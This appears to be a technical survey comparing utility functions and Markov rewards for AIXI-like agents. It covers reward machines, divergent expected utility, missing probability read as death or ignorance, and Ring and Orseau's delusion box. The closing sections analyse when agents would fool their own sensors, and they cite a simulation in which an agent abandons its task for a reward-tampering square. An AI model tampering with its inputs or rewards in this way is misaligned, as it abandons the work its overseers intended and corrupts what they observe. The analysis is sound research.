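In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) proposed a series of increasingly strict axioms for worlds in which the current state determines the probabilities of what comes next. Memorylessness requires that the agent can ignore the past when it compares futures, but still allows each step to multiply the value of the future by any positive number. Additivity fixes this multiplier at 1. Path-obliviousness requires that only the first and last states matter.

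| Axiom | Form of $u$ | A preference that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Memorylessness | $r(x)+m(x)\,u(h)$, with $m(x)>0$ | Wanting a 1 after an odd count and a 0 after an even one |
| Temporal $\gamma$-indifference | $r(x)+\gamma(x)\,u(h)$, with $\gamma(x)$ from 0 to 1 | Counting everything after a certain step double |
| Additivity | $r(x)+u(h)$ | Preferring to delay the worse of two futures |
| Path-obliviousness | $\phi(\text{last state})-\phi(\text{first state})$ | Caring how a figure skater gets across the ice |

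Parity breaks memorylessness because the past reverses the agent's preference between 0 and 1, which no positive multiplier can do. Ordinary discounting breaks additivity. In the example with values 8 and 2, suppose a coin flip decides which future the agent gets. The lottery is worth $\tfrac12\times4+\tfrac12\times2=3$ if the halving step comes before $A$, and $\tfrac12\times8+\tfrac12\times1=4.5$ if it comes before $B$. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh can still accommodate discounting by treating it as a chance that the process ends. A comment under Armstrong's post gives a more serious case against path-obliviousness. Replacing everyone with different, happier people might lead to a better state of the world, but killing everyone to get there would be bad.

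Bowling and colleagues also discuss objectives that break independence, one of the four original axioms. Suppose an agent should maximise the expected value of one measure while keeping the expected value of a second at or above zero. Lottery $A$ averages 1/2 on the first measure and 0 on the second, while $B$ averages 1 and $-1$. The agent prefers $A$, since $B$ violates the constraint. If each is mixed half and half with a third lottery $C$, which averages 0 and 1, both mixtures satisfy the constraint. The mixture with $B$ averages 1/2 on the first measure and the mixture with $A$ only 1/4, so the agent prefers the mixture with $B$, whereas independence requires it to prefer the mixture with $A$.

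A penalty for variance causes a similar problem. An agent receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between another 0 and another 1. If the penalty is large enough, its best policy is to choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. Bowling and colleagues attribute this to temporal $\gamma$-indifference and note that adding the first reward to the state solves the problem. That works here, but a variance penalty also violates independence in general, and no additional memory can fix that. For example, an agent that subtracts twice the variance from the mean is indifferent between a certain 1 and an even chance of 1 or 2. When each is mixed half and half with a certain 0, the values become 0 and $-0.625$, so the agent prefers the first mixture.

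These objectives count against the reward hypothesis, but they aren't utility functions over histories. An agent that maximises the expected value of some $U$ satisfies the first four axioms, so only the additional axiom can prevent it from having a Markov reward. Wyeth and Hutter observe that results of this kind typically rest on Markov assumptions that fail in their setting. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh do assume a Markov world, but Bowling and colleagues allow any environment and restrict the agent's preferences instead.

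### Tasks that a Markov reward cannot express

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) starts from the behaviour a designer wants, in worlds with finitely many states where the agent always knows the current state. The designer specifies a task as a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, or an ordering of trajectories of some fixed length. The paper proves that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express. For some sets of acceptable policies, for example, no Markov reward makes exactly those policies the best ones.

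Their clearest example has two states and two actions, and the agent passes through both states whatever it does. The two acceptable policies are those that take different actions in the two states. If a Markov reward makes both policies optimal, then each action is optimal in each state, so taking the same action in both states is optimal too. A Markov reward also can't express "always move in the same direction" on a grid when any of the four directions is acceptable.

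A utility function over histories can express the two-state task, because it can depend on whether the agent's choices differ. In another of their examples, the only acceptable policy differs from an unacceptable one solely in a state that the agent never reaches. Both policies produce the same history, so neither a Markov reward nor a utility function over histories can separate them. The example is therefore no reason to prefer utility functions to rewards. Bowling and colleagues rule out preferences between such policies by assumption.

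The failures are not rare. Abel and colleagues tested small worlds, usually with four states and three actions, and drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share with one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also give an algorithm for known worlds that either constructs a suitable reward or reports that none exists. Its running time grows polynomially with the size of the problem.

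However, the algorithm requires the world's transition probabilities, and a task may have a suitable reward in each of several worlds but no single reward that works in all of them. This is awkward for an agent like AIXI, which begins with a huge class of possible environments. Using several rewards at once would help, since *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that any set of deterministic policies can be characterised by some set of rewards. According to Bowling and colleagues, though, gaining this extra expressive power means violating at least one of their axioms.

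### Adding memory to the state

Many rewards that depend on the past depend on only a small part of it. Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, in *Rewarding Behaviors*, give the example of a robot that should earn a reward for delivering coffee only if someone has asked for it. The current state shows the delivery but not the request, so the reward isn't Markov. It becomes Markov if the state also records whether a request is outstanding. The designer writes each rewarded behaviour as a logical statement about the past, such as "the goal is true now and someone gave the command earlier", and their algorithm automatically labels each state with the information needed to evaluate the statement. The best policy for the enlarged set of states then provides a best policy for the original problem.

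A reward machine is a convenient way to describe such a memory. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) defines it as a finite set of nodes with a starting node and two rules. Given the current node and the latest input, one rule determines the next node and the other determines the reward. A reward machine for parity requires two nodes, "even" and "odd", and starts at "even".

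| Node before | Percept | Node after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| even | 0 | even | 1 |
| even | 1 | odd | 0 |
| odd | 0 | odd | 0 |
| odd | 1 | even | 1 |

On the percepts 1, 0, 1, 1, the machine moves to the nodes odd, odd, even and odd, and gives rewards of 0, 0, 1 and 0. The percept and the node together determine the reward, but the percept alone doesn't, because the percept 0 gives a reward of 1 at the even node and 0 at the odd node. If the agent can choose its percepts, it can also act optimally knowing only the current node.

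Whether a function passes the window clause depends on what the designer counts as part of a percept. Parity passes when the percept is a single digit. If a small box adds the node's name to each percept, the agent can read the answer from the latest percept, so parity has a window of one step and fails the clause.

Parity needs only one bit of memory, but a function with a fixed window may need far more. Bacchus and colleagues show that "$P$ was true $n$ steps ago" requires $2^n$ labels, because the agent has to remember the last $n$ values of $P$. For $n=20$ that is more than a million. Their algorithm can avoid some of these labels. If the reward requires that $Q$ is true now and that $P$ was true two steps ago, the algorithm expands four basic states into twelve, because it needs less information in the states where $Q$ is false.

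*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that, in a world where the agent alternates between two states, the added memory of reward machines lets them produce an ordering of policies that no Markov reward can. But no finite machine can compute a step utility that is 1 whenever the history contains equally many 1s and 0s, even though this function has a very short definition. A machine with $k$ nodes must reach the same node after two different numbers of 1s, say $i$ and $j$, with both at most $k$. If $i$ zeros follow, the count balances in one case and not in the other, but the machine is at the same node in both and gives the same reward.

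Shehab and colleagues show how to recover the machine from an agent's behaviour without access to the agent's rewards or memory, so a designer need not always write it by hand. If two histories end in the same state but lead the agent to act differently, the machine must be at a different node after each. With $|S|$ states and at most $k$ nodes, histories of up to $|S|k^2$ steps are sufficient, which is eight steps for two states and two nodes. Like the algorithm of Bacchus and colleagues, the method assumes a Markov world with known transition probabilities. In AIXI's setting, adding a node would simplify the reward, but the agent might still need its whole history to predict the next percept.

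### Combining rewards without adding them

Instead of changing the rewards or the states, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Reward Aggregation*, change how the agent combines its rewards. A discounted sum is equal to the first reward plus $\gamma$ times the sum of the rest. A discounted maximum has the same structure:

$$\max\nolimits_\gamma[r_1,r_2,r_3,\dots]=\max\big(r_1,\;\gamma\max\nolimits_\gamma[r_2,r_3,\dots]\big).$$

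Other combinations require more than one number. To compute a mean, the agent tracks a total and a length, then divides at the end. Tang and colleagues show that each such rule leads to its own version of the Bellman equation, which reinforcement learners use to calculate a state's value from the next reward and the next state's value. This method passes a summary of the future backwards, unlike a reward machine, which summarizes the past.

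In a sense, these objectives are still sums. If the rewards are 3, 0 and 5, their maximum is 5, and an agent that remembers the highest reward so far could receive 3, 0 and 2 and add them up. Tang and colleagues' method does not use that extra memory, and it works well without it when outcomes are certain. When outcomes are random, the best choice can depend on past rewards. Suppose an agent wants the highest maximum on average and can choose between a certain 2 and an even chance of 0 or 3. If it has received nothing so far, the certain 2 is better, since the gamble gives an average of 1.5. If it has already received a 2, the gamble is better, since it gives an average maximum of 2.5, while the certain 2 leaves the maximum at 2. The method's policies depend only on the current state, so they cannot distinguish these cases. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the expected maximum differs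 from the maximum of the expected rewards, and leave a full treatment to later work.

Their experiments show that the rule can greatly change an agent's behaviour. In a simulated moon landing, an agent that maximised its worst reward descended cautiously. One that maximised the sum minus the variance stayed in the air until the mission ended, because landing and crashing both produce large rewards, which increase the variance. In a test on investment portfolios, the agent directly maximised the Sharpe ratio, which compares average returns with how much they vary. It achieved 1.12, against 0.48 and 0.29 for two earlier methods. With five runs per method and standard deviations between 0.79 and 1.22, it is far from certain that the agent would keep this lead in further runs.

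### Exact forecasts and the source of the percepts

Armstrong limits the equivalence to logically omniscient agents, which know every consequence of their beliefs, because the agent has to calculate its expected values exactly. When $U$ scores histories and life has a last step, the agent doesn't need exact forecasts, because even inaccurate ones cancel if it subtracts the same number that it used before. But a learning agent may recalculate its old forecasts, and its total reward then depends on how its beliefs changed as well as on $U$. In the example with three percepts, suppose that the agent receives a 1 and now believes that 1s arrive with probability 0.8. Its new forecast is 0.96, and subtracting the original forecast of 0.5 gives a reward of 0.46. If it recalculates the starting forecast with its new belief, it gets 0.896 and a reward of only 0.064. In an endless life, no final reward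 corrects a wrong forecast.

Armstrong suggests that, in practice, utility functions are most useful when the designer knows which outcomes are ideal, and rewards when the designer knows which moves are good. For example, the goal "at least two of the three percepts are 1" takes one short sentence to state, but someone has to work out the forecasts before writing the table of rewards.

None of these conversions changes whether the agent tampers with its senses. The robot that scores 1 for every "bright" is already a reward-maximiser. The robot that loses its score for good once it has hung the photograph has a utility function that reduces to a reward machine with two nodes, which record whether it has ever hung the photograph. Both goals can be written as rewards, but only the first gives the robot a reason to hang the photograph.

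It matters who calculates the reward. In one version of Bowling and colleagues' theory, the designer calculates it from observations that may include more than the agent's own, then sends it to the agent. The designer might see that the lamp is out when the camera reads "bright". But the reward then comes from outside the agent again, and the objection to Bob's button also applies to the designer.

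## Endless histories, histories that stop, and computability

Armstrong's conversion of a lifetime utility into rewards uses the utility's expected value. If the agent may live forever, that expected value may not exist, and even if it exists for every policy, there may be no policy that maximizes it. AIXI's belief distribution also includes hypotheses that predict a few percepts and then nothing more, so the designer has to decide what utility to assign to a history that stops early.

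### Scores without an upper limit

Suppose the robot's lamp collects oil while it is out, so a longer wait before relighting it means more light later. The robot's utility is the number of "dark" reports before the first "bright", or 0 if "bright" never comes. Every history has a finite utility, but there is no highest utility. Now suppose the robot gives probability 1/2 to the hypothesis that the first "bright" will come after 2 "dark" reports whatever it does, 1/4 to the hypothesis that it will come after 4 whatever it does, 1/8 to 8, and so on. Each hypothesis adds 1 to the expected utility, so the total is infinite.

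These probabilities were chosen to cause trouble, but AIXI's own weights cause it too. A very short program can compute a number like $10^{10^{10}}$, so scores can grow far faster than the weights of the programs that produce them shrink. De Blanc (2009) proved a theorem to this effect in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*. His agent gives every computable environment a positive probability, with a lower bound that an algorithm can compute from the environment's program. Its utility depends only on the infinite sequence of percepts. He also assumes that some algorithm can compute, from finite beginnings of that sequence, scores that every continuation will at least match, and that these guaranteed scores have no upper limit. The oil score meets this condition because the first "bright" determines it. Under these assumptions, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite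 or undefined. If the utility also has no lower limit, in the same computable sense, the expected utility is always undefined.

The proof uses $B(n)$, the largest number that any of the first $n$ programs prints. For every computable function $f$, $B(n)>f(n)$ for infinitely many $n$. Given a program that prints the number $N$, de Blanc constructs an environment that matches everything the agent has perceived so far and then delivers percepts worth at least $N$. The construction is computable, so some computable function limits how fast the probabilities of these environments can shrink, while their scores grow like $B$. Infinitely many of them therefore add at least 1 each to the expected utility. These environments deliver the same percepts whatever the agent does, so their terms appear in the expected utility of every policy, and the agent has no basis for choosing among policies.

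*Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc, 2007), an earlier version, covers a single choice in which the agent feeds a number into an unknown function and assigns a utility to the output. In this setting, the expected utilities of a computable utility function converge if and only if the utility function is bounded.

In the later paper, de Blanc considers dropping each assumption. The agent could consider fewer environments, or have a utility function that no algorithm can compute. Its utility could also depend on something other than its percepts. He calls the assumption that utility depends only on percepts perhaps the most philosophically questionable in the paper, since it resembles assuming that people care about their perceptions of their families and not about their families. The theorem would then no longer apply, though the expected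 utility might still diverge. He thinks a bounded utility function may be the simplest solution, and it always works.

Heinisch observes that expected utility stays finite without any such bound if the set of percepts is finite. This holds in Heinisch's model because the agent also plans only up to a fixed last step, so there are finitely many possible histories and one of them has the highest score. A finite set of percepts isn't enough by itself, since the oil score needs only the percepts "bright" and "dark" and still has no upper limit in an endless life.

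Heinisch calls the finite horizon a very problematic assumption. If the agent keeps running past its horizon, the horizon has to move, and a commenter on the post warns that such an agent can make infinitely large mistakes. Suppose the robot always plans ten steps ahead. Its best plan for the oil score is to relight the lamp at the tenth step, but when it reaches that step, its new plan puts the relighting off for another nine steps. It never relights the lamp and scores 0.

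Heinisch also suggests letting utilities take values in the Levi-Civita field, a number system that includes infinite and infinitesimal quantities. This would let a designer rate one outcome as infinitely worse than another. But the sums in de Blanc's theorem still wouldn't converge, because a sum with infinitely many terms of at least 1 has no limit in that field either.

### Goals with no deadline

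A designer might bound the oil score by replacing each score $x$ with $x/(1+x)$, which never reaches 1. If the robot can relight the lamp whenever it likes and does so at step $n$, it has seen $n-1$ "dark" reports, and its new score is

$$\frac{n-1}{n}=1-\frac1n.$$

Relighting at step 10 scores 0.9 and relighting at step 100 scores 0.99, but never relighting scores 0. Every expected utility now exists, but no policy is best because waiting one more step is always better. An agent that always chose the action with the better prospects would wait forever and score 0. Wyeth and Hutter give the same example with a single undiscounted reward of $1-1/t$, which the agent collects the first time it takes a certain action.

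They exclude such cases by requiring the utility function to be continuous. For infinite histories, this means that the gap between the best and worst scores still possible closes as the history gets longer:

$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\Big(\sup_{\omega'\sqsupseteq\,\omega_{1:n}}U(\omega')-\inf_{\omega'\sqsupseteq\,\omega_{1:n}}U(\omega')\Big)=0\quad\text{for every infinite history }\omega,$$

where $\omega'$ ranges over all histories that begin with the first $n$ steps of $\omega$. The squeezed oil score fails on the history in which the robot always waits. However long it has waited, its score could still be 0 or almost 1.

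Continuity guarantees a best policy if the agent has finitely many actions and percepts at each step. For any $\varepsilon>0$, there is then an $n$, the same for every history, after which the score can change by at most $\varepsilon$. (Otherwise the tree of histories whose scores could still change by more than $\varepsilon$ would be infinite. Since it has finitely many branches at each point, it would contain an infinite path, and $U$ would not be continuous there.) For each $n$, fix any rule for the steps after $n$ and choose the best plan for the first $n$ steps. Infinitely many of these plans have the same first action. Infinitely many of those also respond the same way to each possible first percept, and so on. The shared choices define a policy that agrees with near-optimal plans for as many steps as one likes. Since later steps hardly affect the score, no policy can beat it.

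The same argument shows that a continuous utility function is bounded, so de Blanc's problem can't arise.

Any discounted sum of bounded step scores is continuous. If the scores lie between 0 and 1, everything after step $n$ adds at most $\gamma^n/(1-\gamma)$, which shrinks to 0 as $n$ grows. But many goals that are easy to state have utility functions that are not continuous. For example, let $U$ be 1 if the robot ever reaches its goal and 0 if it never does. Until the robot reaches the goal, both values of $U$ remain possible, however much time has passed.

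This need not matter if the robot can reach the goal whenever it likes, but it does matter if the robot has only one attempt and waiting improves its chances. If an attempt at step $n$ succeeds with probability $1-1/n$, the robot again always has a reason to wait one more step. A penalty for delay restores continuity. If reaching the goal at step $n$ scores $\gamma^{n-1}$, an attempt at that step has an expected score of $\gamma^{n-1}(1-1/n)$. With $\gamma=0.9$, this is highest at step 4, at about 0.55, while with $\gamma=0.99$, steps 10 and 11 tie for the highest. Hibbard's goal-seeking agent includes such a penalty through its discount weights. However, the designer now has to specify how much a delay reduces the score, which the original goal left open.

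Goals of the form "this never happens" also fail the condition, but they always have a best policy. Suppose $U$ is 1 if the camera never reports "dark" and 0 otherwise. However long the camera has reported "bright", its next report could be "dark". But for any given step, the policy built from the best finite plans is at least as likely to keep the reports "bright" through that step as any other policy is to keep them "bright" forever. So continuity is sufficient for a best policy to exist, but not necessary. Continuity also ensures that Armstrong's rewards add up to $U$ over an endless history.

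### Programs that fall silent

An environment program might return three percepts and then compute forever without returning a fourth. AIXI can't exclude such programs, because no algorithm can list exactly the programs that never stall. Given such an algorithm, one could write a program whose $n$th output differs, for every $n$, from the $n$th output of the $n$th program on the list. The new program would never stall, yet it would be missing from the list. Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff Induction* that including the stalling programs avoids this contradiction, because the $n$th program may have no $n$th output to differ from.

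The price is that the probabilities of the next percept may add up to less than 1. Mathematicians call such a function a semimeasure. Its missing probability after a history $h$ and an action $a$ is

$$L_\nu(ha)=1-\sum_{e}\nu(e\mid ha).$$

Suppose programs with 0.5 of the total weight predict "bright", programs with 0.3 predict "dark", and programs with the remaining 0.2 return nothing. If "bright" is worth 3 and "dark" is worth 1, the expected score depends on how we interpret the missing 0.2 of probability.

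### Missing probability as death

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the missing probability as the agent's chance of dying. A policy chooses an action after each percept, so if no percept arrives, the agent never acts again. They prove that for an agent that maximises reward, dying is equivalent to entering a state it can never leave, where every reward is 0. In the example, the expected score is $0.5\times3+0.3\times1=1.8$.

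Nobody chose that zero, and it can change what the agent does. In ordinary reinforcement learning with an endless life, adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change which policy is best. Here the constant doesn't apply after death. Suppose the robot gets 0.2 at every step while it runs and can also take an action that certainly ends its life. It keeps running. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, running gives $-0.8$ a step and death still gives 0, so the robot ends its life at once. Martin and colleagues prove both results for an agent that knows its environment, with rewards that are never negative in the first case and always negative in the second.

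They tentatively suggest using this as a safety device. An agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it became competent enough, so nobody would have to specify or enforce a condition for shutting it down. They acknowledge that such an agent would also be dangerous, and that giving it a reasonably safe way to destroy itself is a significant design problem.

Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of death tends to zero along the history it experiences. Suppose it gives equal probability to an environment in which every relighting carries a one in two chance of death and to a safe one that predicts the same percepts. After it survives ten relightings, the odds in favour of the safe environment are 1,024 to 1, even if the danger is real. Only the agent's death would be evidence for the dangerous environment, and the agent can't learn from that. It may still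 believe that jumping off a cliff would kill it, because it never jumps and so gets no evidence that it would survive.

A general lifetime utility has no running total of rewards to use as a default. It must score every possible history, which now includes finite histories that end in death, so the designer has to decide, for example, how much it is worth to keep a lamp lit for three steps and then stop existing. Choosing this value explicitly is better than assigning death a value of zero without noticing, but only if the missing probability represents death.

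Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that it does. In his post *AIXI with general utility functions*, Wyeth writes that he doesn't think the death interpretation has been sufficiently justified. Sterkenburg regards semimeasures as primarily a formal necessity, and asks why we should not simply encode the possibility of an ending in the sequence itself. A robot's designer could do this by adding a percept that means "the robot has been destroyed". But the stalling programs would remain in the mixture, and their missing probability would still need an interpretation.

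### Missing probability as ignorance

A program that stalls may just have failed to make a prediction. Wyeth and Hutter propose an interpretation in which the missing 0.2 gives no information about what comes next. The probability of "bright" could then be anything from 0.5 to 0.7, and "dark" has the rest.

A set of candidate distributions like this is called a credal set. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) defines one as a closed and convex set of probability distributions, so it includes its boundary and every mixture of its members. Credal sets represent uncertainty that no single distribution can capture. The paper's agents also judge choices by the lowest expected value over a set, but each member of their sets combines a probabilistic part with a fixed offset.

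Wyeth and Hutter calculate the value with the Choquet integral, a way of averaging when probabilities don't add up. For a score $f$ that is never negative,

$$\oint f\,d\nu=\int_0^\infty \nu(f\ge b)\,db.$$

In the example, the score is certain to be at least 1, because both possible percepts are worth at least that much, so the levels of $b$ from 0 to 1 contribute 1. The levels from 1 to 3 require "bright", which has a guaranteed probability of 0.5, so they contribute $2\times0.5=1$. The total is 2. Giving all the missing probability to "dark" yields the same expected score, $0.5\times3+0.5\times1=2$, because for bounded scores and semimeasures of this kind the Choquet integral equals the lowest expected score over the credal set.

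When the possible rewards include 0 and are never negative, the worst continuation gives a reward of 0 forever, the same as death. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the Choquet value then equals AIXI's usual value. The standard reward agent therefore behaves identically under both interpretations, so it can't help anyone decide between them.

### The perilous environment

Wyeth and Hutter describe an environment in which the interpretations give different values. Action 1 pays a reward of 1 and is safe. Action 2 pays 2, but each time the agent takes it, there is a one in two chance that the interaction stops before the reward arrives. The discount weight at step $t$ is $2^{-t}$. Under the death interpretation, always taking action 1 and always taking action 2 are worth

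$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}2^{-t}\cdot1=1\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}2^{-t}\cdot2^{-t}\cdot2=\frac23.$$

The second sum has an extra factor of $2^{-t}$ because the agent receives its $t$th reward only if it survives $t$ risks. The safe policy is better.

They also note that the Choquet value of the risky policy is higher than 2/3, because 0 is not a possible reward in this environment. They don't give the value or say whether it changes the agent's choice, so the calculations in the rest of this subsection are not theirs. If the only possible rewards are 1 and 2, the worst continuation pays 1 at every step. The interaction stops at step $t$ with probability $2^{-t}$, and a reward of 1 from that step onwards is worth $2^{-(t-1)}$. The risky policy is therefore worth

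$$\frac23+\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}2^{-t}\cdot2^{-(t-1)}=\frac23+\frac23=\frac43.$$

The safe policy has no missing probability and is still worth 1, so the choice reverses. An agent that prepares for the worst always takes the risk, because the worst outcome it can imagine is worth the same as the safe policy.

The agent's choice also depends on rewards it never receives. If the designer adds 0 to the list of possible rewards, even though this environment never gives that reward, the risky policy's value falls back to 2/3 and the agent chooses the safe policy. In general, if the lowest possible reward is $m$, the risky policy has value $\tfrac23(1+m)$, so the agent chooses it whenever $m$ is above 1/2.

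Under the death interpretation, the choice depends instead on where the designer sets zero on the reward scale. The table shows what happens when the designer subtracts 1 or 2 from both rewards, which are the only ones possible.

| Rewards for actions 1 and 2 | Safe policy | Risky policy, death | Risky policy, ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 4/3 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| −1 and 0 | −1 | 0 | −2/3 |

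The agent that fears death plays safe only in the first row. The other agent, which treats the missing probability as ignorance, takes the risk in every row, always by a margin of 1/3. This restores the usual rule that adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the agent's choices. But if the interaction really does end in the robot's destruction, this agent is reckless in every row.

A common alternative is Solomonoff's normalisation, which drops the hypotheses that make no prediction and rescales the rest. In the lamp example, the probabilities become 0.625 and 0.375. In the perilous environment, the agent expects a reward of 2 at every step, so the risky policy is worth 2 and the danger no longer affects the calculation. Wyeth and Hutter see no canonical way to redistribute the missing probability. Sterkenburg adds that the normalised version is only limit-computable, and asks why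 one shouldn't then average over all limit-computable distributions.

### AIXI with a utility function

Wyeth and Hutter's definition of utility-based AIXI covers both interpretations. They prove that any semimeasure of the usual kind corresponds to exactly one ordinary probability distribution $P$ over finite and infinite histories together, in which the probability of a finite history is the chance that the interaction stops right there. Given a continuous utility function $U$ that is never negative and scores both kinds of history, the value of a policy is

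$$V^{\pi}_{\nu,U}=\sum_{h\text{ finite}}P_{\nu^\pi}(h)\,U(h)+\int_{\text{infinite histories}}U\,dP_{\nu^\pi}.$$

Utility-based AIXI is the policy that maximises this value when $\nu$ is the mixture of all environments that a program can approximate from below, each weighted by $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is the length of the shortest program that describes that environment. Continuity must now also hold for finite histories, so a long history that stops must have a score close to those of its continuations.

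The Choquet integral is the special case of the ordinary value in which each interrupted history gets the lowest score that any of its continuations could have had. The dispute about missing probability is therefore about how to score interrupted histories. Under the death interpretation, the designer can choose these scores within the limits of continuity, whereas the ignorance interpretation fixes them at the lowest value. Some choices have no Choquet equivalent, such as a utility function that ranks an early death above a miserable life.

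Fixing the scores in this way has a computational advantage. A quantity is lower semicomputable if a program can print a rising series of estimates that converges to it, though nobody knows how far the estimates still have to rise. For a limit-computable quantity, the estimates may also fall. Wyeth and Hutter prove that if $U$ is continuous, nonnegative and lower semicomputable on infinite histories, and the environment's probabilities are lower semicomputable, then the Choquet value of the best policy is also lower semicomputable.

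The reason is easiest to see if $U$ is computable. Let $\underline U(h)$ be the lowest score that any continuation of $h$ could have, and let $h^-$ be $h$ without its last step. The Choquet value of a policy is

$$\underline U(\varnothing)+\sum_{h\neq\varnothing}\nu^\pi(h)\,\big[\underline U(h)-\underline U(h^-)\big].$$

The guaranteed score never falls as the history grows, so no bracket is negative, and each better estimate of a probability can only raise the total. In the perilous environment, the guaranteed score starts at 1, and each reward of 2 raises it by $2^{-t}$ with probability $2^{-t}$, so the total is again $1+\tfrac13=\tfrac43$. To approximate the value of the best policy, a program can run these calculations for different policies in parallel and keep the highest total so far.

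With negative rewards, the value under the death interpretation is no longer lower semicomputable in general. Some of the terms are negative, so a better estimate of a probability may lower the total.

The theorem makes it easier to approximate how well the best policy does, but the agent still has to choose an action. It does so by comparing the estimated values of two actions, and the lower estimate may later overtake the other. Leike and Hutter prove that even finding a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best is undecidable, so no algorithm that is guaranteed to stop can do it. Their limit-computable agent relied only on the weaker kind of approximation, and Wyeth and Hutter say that the new theorem doesn't directly improve on it. They think the theorem might help prove that AIXI*tl*, a version of AIXI with limits on computing time and program length, converges to the ideal.

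Updating on evidence also causes a problem, because the agent must divide by the probability of what it has already perceived, and the result falls as the estimate of that probability rises. Wyeth and Hutter avoid the division by maximising the undivided value of the histories that begin with the agent's actual past. This doesn't change which policy is best, because the divisor would be the same for every policy.

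They describe their analysis as exploratory and leave the main philosophical question open. Ignorance about the missing probability doesn't by itself justify assuming the worst, and they suggest that someone might find a principled way to normalise it instead. They also plan to study utility functions that are harder to compute. Their conference paper doesn't include complete proofs. Wyeth adds in his post that the paper doesn't directly tackle the problem of writing down a utility function that is both safe and useful, which he doesn't expect to be easy.

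Its conditions do nothing to exclude the unsafe ones, since the discounted count of "bright" reports, which favours the photograph, meets them all.

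## Why a function of all observations still favours self-deception

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) argue that if an agent can take control of its own input, a subtle function of everything the camera has ever reported is no harder to fool than a simple count of "bright" reports. They compare four agents that maximise different things and conclude that three of them would deceive themselves.

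### The delusion box and four agents

Ring and Orseau place a delusion box between the agent and an inner environment, which contains everything else. Each action has two parts, $a_t=\langle d_t,a^e_t\rangle$. The inner environment responds to $a^e_t$ with an observation $o^e_t$, the box runs the program $d_t$ on it, and the agent receives only the result:

$$o_t=d_t(o^e_t).$$

The box initially passes every observation through unchanged, but the agent can make it output anything. The robot's photograph works like a box with a single program, "always output 'bright'". A screen in front of the lens that the robot controls would be close to the full device. The agent doesn't know at first that its actions have two parts, so it has to discover the box through experience.

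All four agents plan by the same rule as Hibbard's agent. At step $t$, the agent weights the score of step $k$ by $w(t,k)$ and takes the action with the highest expected weighted total. In the table, $m$ is a constant and $\rho(h)$ is the total prior probability of the environments consistent with the history $h$.

| Agent | Step utility $u(h)$ | Weight $w(t,k)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The latest reward, from 0 to 1 | 1 if $k-t\le m$, else 0 |
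| Goal-seeking | $g(o_1,\dots,o_{\lvert h\rvert})$, which is 1 at the step where the agent reaches its goal, else 0 | $2^{t-k}$ |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 if the agent predicted its observation correctly, else 0 | 1 if $k-t\le m$, else 0 |
| Knowledge-seeking | $-\rho(h)$ | 1 if $k-t=m$, else 0 |

Only the reinforcement-learning agent's utility is sure to have a fixed window. The function $g$ may depend on every observation since the first, and the last two utilities depend on the agent's beliefs, which reflect its whole history. None of the agents can alter its own code here. (The Simpleton Gambit, in which an agent can gain reward by giving up its intelligence, drops that restriction.)

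### When the reward agent uses the box

Let $P$ be the agent's probability that the box exists, and $r$ the average reward it expects in a world with a box if it leaves the box alone. If it programs the box to output a reward of 1 at every step, its average reward is at least $P$, because it gets 1 if the box exists and no less than 0 if it doesn't. If it leaves the box alone, it gets $r$ in a world with a box and at most 1 in a world without one, so its average is at most $rP+1-P$. Using the box is therefore better once

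$$P>rP+1-P,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad P>\frac{1}{2-r}.$$

For $r=0.5$ the threshold is 2/3, and for $r=0.9$ it is about 0.91. Because $r$ is always below 1, the threshold is too. If the robot's reward is 1 for "bright" and relighting works half the time, it will hang the photograph once it is more than two-thirds sure that this will fool the camera.

The agent may well use the box at a lower $P$, because the calculation assumes that an honest agent would earn the full reward of 1 in any world without a box. If the agent expects the same $r$ whether or not a box exists, honesty is worth $r$ and the agent prefers the box once $P>r$. In the lamp example, this lowers the threshold from 2/3 to 1/2.

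The inequality follows from these assumptions, but Ring and Orseau don't prove that $P$ will ever reach the threshold. They assume that the agent has already explored enough to be as confident as the argument requires, and they present their results as "statements" with "arguments" rather than as theorems. Hibbard remarks that the arguments look formal but are not complete proofs, and adds that an agent can bring $P$ as close to 1 as it likes by exploring.

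The agent can learn this by exploring, but it may not choose to explore. *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) cites a theorem that AIXI doesn't always explore enough to find the best policy, because at some point it expects too little gain from exploring further. A robot that never brought anything near its lens might leave $P$ at 0.1 for ever and tend its lamp honestly, but its designer would then be relying on the robot's ignorance.

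Aslanides also ran a simulation in which the agent's model of its world already included a way to tamper. A reward-maximising agent searched a maze for a dispenser that gave rewards. Another square in the maze altered the agent so that all its later percepts carried the maximum reward. The agent abandoned its search and went straight to this square as soon as the square was within its planning range of six steps. It did nothing useful afterwards, because every action gave the same reward.

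### A goal that depends on every observation

The goal-seeking agent matters most here, because its utility can depend on everything it has ever observed. Let $n$ be the length of the shortest string of further observations that would satisfy the goal, and $l$ the number of steps the agent needs to reach the goal honestly. Each step of delay halves the score. Programming the box to output the shortest string is worth at least $P\cdot2^{-n}$, and the honest route is worth at most $2^{-l}$, so the agent uses the box once

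$$P>2^{\,n-l}.$$

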